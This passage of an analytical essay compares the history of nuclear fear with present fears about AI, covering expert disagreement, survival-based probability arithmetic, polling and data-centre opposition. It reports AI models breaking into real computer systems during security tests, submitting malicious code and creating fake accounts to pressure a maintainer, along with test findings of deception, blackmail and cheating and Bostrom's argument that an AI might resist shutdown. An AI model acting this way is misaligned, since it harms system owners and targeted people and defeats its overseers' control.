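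Weart does not use his history to dismiss the danger of nuclear war. He reminded Pethokoukis that the presidents of the United States and Russia can each launch hundreds of missiles on their own authority, and that China's leader probably can too. "We're all in denial about that," he said, and he thinks people have been since about 1965. Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* similarly compares the world's calm about nuclear weapons to the way people live with the chance of being run over. The philosopher Günther Anders thought in 1957 that such calm showed a lack of courage. "Have the courage to be afraid," he wrote, in a passage that Real Life's *Balance of Terrors* quotes.

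Weart also thinks an unlikely disaster can justify alarm. He told Pethokoukis that climate scientists' graphs imply about a 5 per cent chance of more than 4.5 degrees of warming if countries meet their current pledges. He quoted two of those scientists, who said that nobody would board an airplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. People who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent reason the same way. Much less evidence supports their figure, because climate modellers can check their work against temperature records and nobody has a record of superintelligent machines.

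### A layman in 1933

UnHerd's *AI's 1930s moment* (2025) compares someone without technical training who must decide whom to believe about AI today with an educated reader in the early 1930s. The essay doesn't mention Weart, but it uses some of the same history. Soddy thought people might one day release the energy in atoms. Rutherford, speaking in Leicester on 11 September 1933, called that energy "a very poor kind of thing", according to the report reproduced by Today in Science History, and said hopes of using it were moonshine. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

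The layman of 1933 could not have known that. A bomb as powerful as ten thousand tons of dynamite was science fiction, thanks to Wells, but UnHerd's writer points out that this did not make the idea false. The writer thinks laymen are in the same position today, because three pioneers of modern AI disagree about its danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The essay argues that a layman should be uncertain when such experts disagree, and that it is reasonable to be scared if you are uncertain whether a technology could destroy civilisation. The writer still expects AI to do mostly good.

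The disagreement in 1933 was narrower than this suggests. Rutherford was talking about firing protons at lithium, and he was right that this method used far more energy than it released. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. A careful reader of both men could have learned that the energy was certainly there and that nobody yet knew how to get it out, which is more useful than knowing that two experts disagree.

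The UnHerd argument also relies on an example chosen with hindsight. Francis Aston's 1922 warning about exploding oceans came from an eminent scientist too, and it was unfounded. The argument gives a layman a reason to take a warning seriously but no way to judge how seriously. It is right, though, that people can dismiss a claim for too long because it sounds fantastic. In March 1941 a British committee concluded unanimously that an atomic bomb was feasible and urgent. Even so, according to the Nuclear Museum, President Roosevelt's closest scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush, was sceptical of such "wild notions".

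### Warnings that proved right

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) describes attending a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, as a journalist in 2015. He was dismayed to find them preoccupied with AI when they could have been discussing malaria nets, and said so in an article for Vox. He now finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

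Matthews had relied on two rules of thumb, and both misled him. He assumed that if the matter were serious, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted any claim that required a series of imaginative leaps, which is close to rejecting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and when Matthews wrote, it was heading for $650 billion or more. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Landau-Taylor criticises, and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025. Their main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

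Landau-Taylor doubts that anyone can show superhuman machines to be near. These forecasters have judged the pace of progress well, which answers part of his case but does not show that they are right about catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* accepted that they had been right about AI's progress but called their effect on its risks "a different debate". Matthews works for a foundation that has long funded research on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge, though he does mention the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

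henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, replies that some of the people who saw the danger early helped to create it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped to invent a method of training language models on human feedback. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Others in the same circle found that larger models improve predictably, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. henryaj compares them with Szilard, who first tried to keep the chain reaction secret and then, fearing a German bomb, pressed the United States to build its own. Others might have made the same discoveries anyway, as henryaj concedes.

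Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argues that AI is dangerous and that much of the talk about the danger has been bad. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that some of the least sensible commentators became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and the backlash made politicians less willing to act. He thinks prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom. But he believes the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

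Amodei tries to make his own argument without prophecy. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to work many times faster than everyone else. A national security adviser would worry about what that country wanted and who controlled it. He argues that AI systems behave unpredictably, that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that the harm they can do grows with their abilities. This is a more modest claim than the view that training inevitably makes them seek power, which he rejects as a tidy theory with hidden assumptions. He also rejects the view that trained AI systems cannot turn dangerous, since tests have already produced deception, blackmail and cheating.

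In one of Amodei's examples, the old stories contribute to the danger. Developers train language models on huge amounts of writing, including many stories in which AIs rebel against humanity. He suggests that these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so lead it to rebel. Uranium, by contrast, behaves the same whatever anyone writes about it. If Amodei is right, it is not reassuring to find Čapek's plot in today's fears, because models are trained on that plot too.

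Amodei partly follows the pattern he criticises. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", with "a hugely better world" on the other side, which is very close to what Weart means by transmutation. He also sells the technology he warns about, and thinks stopping its development is not feasible. These are reasons to read him carefully, but his evidence about how AI systems behave in tests does not depend on his metaphors or his income.

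### Giving fear an object

The essayist who brought Weart into the AI debate in June 2026 accepts that the image of a creation escaping its maker is older than any computer. The essayist thinks people are often right to worry but for the wrong reasons, and that the useful question is how a vague dread becomes something a society can act on.

The essayist compares the effect of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the process Weart describes in the history of nuclear fear, because the book gave an existing anxiety a clearer shape and so made it easier to discuss and spread. Bostrom argued that even an AI without malice might resist being switched off and gather resources, because both would help it reach its goal, and that it might cooperate only until it no longer needed to. The comparison is loose, since nuclear images spread because anyone could picture them, while Bostrom's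 machine is hard to picture. UnHerd's writer observes that most people still think of *The Terminator*.

The essayist's main point is that AI has had no Hiroshima. After 1945, people who feared nuclear weapons could point to a date, photographs and survivors who could describe what had happened to them. AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026, but nothing on the scale of Hiroshima has occurred. Arrowsmith Press' *The Sky Did Not Burn* similarly contrasts the bomb, an obvious weapon whose visible horror eventually made treaties possible, with AI, which arrives as a child's tutor or a scheduling assistant.

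The essayist thinks three works gave nuclear fear a specific object. *Dr. Strangelove* made the people in charge absurd enough to be angry with. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* showed the end of the world through one family and its garden. Svetlana Alexievich's interviews with survivors of Chernobyl recorded who had looked away and how. The essayist wants fear of AI to be equally specific and to focus on a particular audit a company skipped, a release that bypassed a safety review, or an exemption somebody signed.

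This is sensible advice, but the historical evidence for it is weak. The essayist names three arms treaties, from 1963, 1972 and 1987. *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, after the first of them, and Alexievich's book appeared in 1997, after all three. Only *On the Beach*, published in 1957, came early enough to have helped with the 1963 test ban.

The essayist also gives a counterexample, flying, which became extraordinarily safe without any film or novel to make the public face its dangers. After a series of disasters in the 1970s, airlines let crews report mistakes without punishment, studied how cockpit conversations had broken down, and trained people accordingly. If AI companies could do the same, public fear might be unnecessary. The essayist doubts this for two reasons. Some of the risks are political, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and those companies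 can't be expected to fix that themselves. AI developers also often can't see what has gone wrong, as pilots usually could. A third difference seems more important than either of these. Airlines improved by learning from crashes, which would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone.

### What nuclear fear achieved and what it cost

The best evidence that fear can do good is the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Weart told Pethokoukis that Kennedy and Khrushchev saw that the public was terrified of what they were doing, and that this was bad for them as leaders. The protesters had made fallout their issue, so the pressure ended when the fallout did. Fear got governments to deal with fallout, which people could measure in milk, but not with the larger danger.

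The harm from nuclear fear is easiest to see after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Weart told Pethokoukis that 2,000 people died in the immediate evacuation, and that burning coal in place of nuclear power in Japan and Germany killed 40,000, a figure he first gave as 400,000 and immediately corrected. Published figures broadly support him but differ in detail. Fukushima Prefecture attributes roughly 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, but many came months or years later, from illness, stress and interrupted care. The climate researchers Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Japan and Germany could together have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out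 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

Nuclear fear did not cause all of these deaths. Germany had first passed a law in 2002 to close its reactors, so the accident sped up an existing policy. Officials in Fukushima had to decide whether to evacuate while reactors were melting down and nobody knew how much radiation would escape. Better plans for moving frail patients would have saved lives even if people had been just as afraid. Still, the coal deaths continued for years after the emergency, when governments had time to compare the risks.

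The treaty is hard to weigh against these deaths because its main benefits cannot be counted. If it made nuclear war even slightly less likely, that could outweigh every death after Fukushima, but nobody knows whether it did. Its effect on health depends on whether small doses of radiation are harmful, which scientists have long disputed. If they cause harm in proportion to their size, the ban prevented cancers worldwide, and the evacuation prevented some too. If they are harmless, as Weart suspects, most of the evacuation was a mistake, and the campaigners of the 1950s won their treaty with an exaggerated claim.

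Weart thinks that if the authorities at Fukushima had left people in their homes and perhaps handed out iodine pills, nobody would have died. The error is easier to see now than it was in March 2011. Evacuation seemed cautious, so its dangers got less attention than the radiation did. Amodei has a related concern about AI regulation. He wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" because rules can backfire or worsen the problem they address, but he is open to much stronger action if evidence of imminent, concrete danger appears.

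## Where the two histories match and where they part

Landau-Taylor and Mueller both rely on a long run of predicted disasters that never happened. How reassuring this is depends on how confident the predictions were.

### What survival proves

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this decade and that it has no chance of doing so. Humanity then survives the decade. The chance of that was 90 per cent under the first claim and 100 per cent under the second. Multiplying each claim's starting probability by the chance of survival under it gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second. The first claim's probability is now 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent, so a decade of survival has lowered it by less than three percentage points.

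The probability that a claim of 90 per cent risk is right falls much further, from 50 per cent to about 9. If the claim were right, the chance of survival would have been only 10 per cent, so it contributes 0.05 (half of 0.10) to a total of 0.55. The table shows the same calculation for longer periods, up to the eight decades since Hiroshima.

| Claimed risk per decade | Belief after one decade | After three decades | After eight decades |
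|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost zero |

The record is therefore strong evidence against Morgenthau's view that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, but hardly any evidence against people who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Mueller complains that nobody can prove such people wrong, and he is nearly right, because it would take about 22 decades of survival to bring their estimate down to 9 per cent. But it is just as hard to prove an engineer wrong who gives an old dam a 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and the people living below the dam would still want to know about that risk.

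Landau-Taylor could reply that even odds are too generous a starting point. If the same kind of reasoning has produced one false alarm after another, a listener might give the next one a one in ten chance of being right, and the surviving decade would then barely matter. This is the best use of the record, but it works mainly against confident alarms. If ten separate warnings of a 10 per cent risk were all correct, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that no disaster happened.

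Extinction also differs from other disasters because it leaves nobody to look back on it. Survivors will always find that humanity has come through every danger so far, whether the world was safe or merely lucky. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all about the risk. That would leave confidence in the 10 per cent claim at 50 per cent instead of 47, but it would also leave confidence in the 90 per cent claim at 50 per cent, which seems far too high. The argument also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. The war Morgenthau predicted would probably have left some, so the fact that it didn't happen counts fully against his prediction.

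Forecasts of smaller catastrophes are easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 15 per cent. If no such catastrophe happened by 2030, someone who had been 50 per cent confident in the whole set of forecasts would then be about 13 per cent confident.

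The risks are surely not independent, so the real drop would be smaller. People would also argue over whether democratic norms had collapsed, and new precautions would change the conditions the forecast assumed. Still, someone who makes many modest forecasts about events that leave survivors can be publicly shown to be wrong within a few years.

### Hope, shock and decline

In Weart's history, hope for nuclear energy gave way to shock, the fear moved from bombs to reactors, and after 1986 it declined. Newspaper coverage shows something like that shock for AI. *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, in The Conversation, reports that two researchers searched three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for articles that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After removing pieces about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease,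 climate change or AI. Nuclear war was mentioned most until the Cold War ended, and climate and disease overtook it in the 1990s. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

The count tracks a word, so an article that ridicules AI doom counts as much as one that predicts it. Removing entertainment also removed the films in which Weart finds much of his evidence. But people still worried about the bomb when AI passed nuclear war. *Nuclear fear and anxiety* (Wertsch, 2025) describes how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine revived nuclear anxiety. Traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a nuclear explosion would destroy in a chosen place, rose to 20 times its normal level.

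Opinion surveys show a less dramatic change than the newspapers do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 report. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a more worried public when she spoke to Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Pew's surveys showed that people were increasingly apprehensive about AI and feared that it would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it. The two accounts are compatible if people have grown more worried but still expect benefits.

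AI has not become a leading political concern, however. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low among public issues. In 1959, most Americans ranked war first. AI has had no event like Hiroshima, and the political effect of the bombing suggests how much difference such an event makes. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. Under one of these, the Baruch Plan, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the opportunity soon passed.

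It is too early to look for a decline in fear of AI, and nuclear history gives little reason to expect a lasting one. Wertsch describes nuclear anxiety peaking in 1962 and the 1980s and reviving in 2022, with quieter periods in between. That pattern fits Weart's remark that the fears had gone "underground" better than it fits Landau-Taylor's account, in which the public loses interest.

### Dread and the unknown

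The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues offered a way to compare fears without tracing their history. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains that they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, how new it is and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Some ratings tended to rise and fall together, and across repeated studies the researchers reduced them to a few broader dimensions.

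The two best-known dimensions of risk perception are dread and the unknown. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* defines dread as the extent to which a hazard seems frightening, uncontrollable, fatal, unfair, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The unknown covers hazards that people cannot observe, do not understand or will feel only later. A third dimension is the number of people exposed. Fallout scores high on all three, which may be why it alarmed people so much more than the blast had. Slovic's approach can explain this difference without reference to alchemy, although old stories might help explain why people dread one invisible hazard more than another.

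AI doom seems to belong near fallout on the map of perceived risks because the imagined disaster is uncontrollable, involuntary and hard to see coming, but recent work makes the map itself less certain. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI and nuclear energy. One dimension, close to dread, dominated the ratings and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought a hazard was. Newness and lack of knowledge, which were expected to form a separate dimension, were linked at least as strongly to this one. *Public health crisis as a stress test* similarly found that the two dimensions did not always reappear in American views of Covid-19, mpox and their vaccines.

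The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that American views of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI had become more common in daily life. One year is a short test, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of distrust, we would expect distrust to fall as people got used to AI. People rated AI scientists below climate scientists, chiefly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. That complaint is about how developers behave, and Weart likewise attributes much of the anger at the Atomic Energy Commission to how the agency behaved.

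Usefulness might calm people more than familiarity does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that in earlier research on several technologies, people tended to see the useful ones as safer and the risky ones as less beneficial. People who use a chatbot every day can see what it is good for, but they can't tell a reactor's electricity from a coal plant's.

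### Data centres in the place of reactors

The fight over data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run their models, is the most likely case of displacement in the AI debate. The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* argues that people have little idea how to oppose distant problems such as an unaccountable class of tech moguls, but that a data centre makes all of them local. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes a Vox headline that makes a similar point: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Weart makes the same kind of argument about protesters who could do nothing about missiles and turned to reactors.

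Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built locally, while 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, the building that Weart's subjects feared most. Opposition to a local nuclear plant had fallen from 63 per cent in 2001 (Gallup, 2026).

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources, especially water and energy. Others named pollution, traffic or higher bills, and most of the few remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. On its face, this is evidence against displacement, though not conclusive, because people who have shifted a fear onto an easier target will presumably give reasons that suit the target. But a defender of the theory could explain away any answer this way, so the argument should carry little weight without other evidence.

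A poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners seems to provide some evidence that opposition to data centres is symbolic. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8 per cent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, and calls the buildings a "stand-in" for broader anger about AI. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears without the same figure for supporters, since most people may not know of one nearby. The poll also found that just 34 per cent opposed a data centre near their home, less than half Gallup's figure. Differences in wording and sampling may explain part of the gap. Milltown advises leading AI companies, which have an interest in treating local complaints as symbolic.

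Even if people oppose data centres as a way to fight AI, they have chosen a sensible target. Gordin objected that Weart overlooked the physical links between reactors and bombs. Data centres are more closely linked to AI than reactors were to warheads, because a country can build a reactor without building a bomb, but nobody can train a leading AI model without a great many computers. Brookings cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly would see that as a direct result.

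The campaign against data centers may still repeat the main weakness of the fight against fallout. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that AI companies would rather debate how fast they build than how schools, hospitals and law firms should use their products. A company could win over a town by recycling its water and paying for its own electricity without making its models any less capable, much as the superpowers quieted protest by moving their tests underground.

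No published experiment appears to test displacement for AI directly. The closest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tests whether talk of doom takes attention away from present harms. This is a common criticism of people who warn of extinction, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms, and the University of Zurich says that this concern persisted even after they had read apocalyptic warnings.

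So one fear of AI need not displace another, at least during an online survey. The displacement Weart describes took years, and a few headlines cannot reproduce it. A study of nuclear power suggests a better design. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology the numbers described. Researchers could describe a warehouse with a given demand for water and power, and tell only half the respondents that it would run AI. If that half objected more, the extra opposition would be to AI rather than to the use of water and power. Researchers would still have to ask whether those respondents feared extinction, unemployment or something else.

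### Tests that got out

Some of the evidence about AI concerns what the systems did and has little to do with images. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October.

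No catastrophe followed, and the British institute said that its incident caused no harm. The models in Anthropic's cases believed they were in a simulation, which might partly excuse them. But when the institute replayed its own scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Here the thing people fear is also the evidence for the fear, a system that attacks computers it has no right to attack. A sceptic cannot explain the break-ins by pointing to *Frankenstein*, although old stories may affect how far people extrapolate from the break-ins.

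The crew of the *Lucky Dragon* were also harmed by a test they had no part in. But one of them died, and parents who had never been near the Pacific could worry about the same fallout in their children's milk. The break-ins of 2026 left no comparable victim and no substance that a household could measure. The polls described above came before the disclosures, so they cannot show whether the disclosures changed anyone's mind. Governments did react. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), reported that Australia's prime minister called an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health data portal "completely unacceptable", while describing its direct effects as minor.

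The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. The hydrogen bomb at Bikini was the kind of weapon that countries would use in a war, so anyone could work out what a hundred of them would do to a hundred cities. The AI models of 2026 are not the superintelligence that people fear. Their conduct supports Amodei's claim that AI systems behave unpredictably and sometimes destructively, but predicting extinction from a break-in requires further assumptions about how capable later models will be and whether people can stop them.

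### A slower disaster

In the commentary from Stanford FSI, also published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack challenge the assumption behind comparisons with nuclear war that an AI disaster would be sudden. Most of the harm in a nuclear winter would come through the climate and the food supply, and it would reach countries that no missile had hit. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI is already disturbing connected systems in a similar way, through disinformation, polarising algorithms and fabricated media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

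The experts in the 2026 survey had similarly wide concerns. When asked to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most, 27 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, 24 per cent the centralisation of power and 22 per cent disinformation. No single danger dominated as nuclear war did in 1959. Several of these harms could make others worse. For example, a public that cannot agree on the facts will find it harder to stop a few companies or officials from gaining power.

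Nuclear winter begins with an event nobody could miss, but a gradual AI disaster might not. Citizens could demand that leaders never launch the missiles, but it is less clear what they should demand when no single product or decision does most of the damage. Comparing AI to nuclear winter also leaves out the scenario that worries Hubinger and Coxon most, in which AI kills everyone within a few years. If that danger is real, replacing it with a slower one would make the argument calmer but less accurate.

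Landau-Taylor counts nuclear winter among the false alarms, but it is a prediction about what would happen if cities burned in a nuclear war, and no such war has tested it. Scientists are still studying it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) discusses whether a limited nuclear exchange could stay below the level that causes an irreversible winter, and whether studying such exchanges might make leaders more willing to use the weapons. Many warnings about AI are also conditional, describing what would follow if companies built superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. If years pass without anyone building it, that won't show the warnings were wrong.
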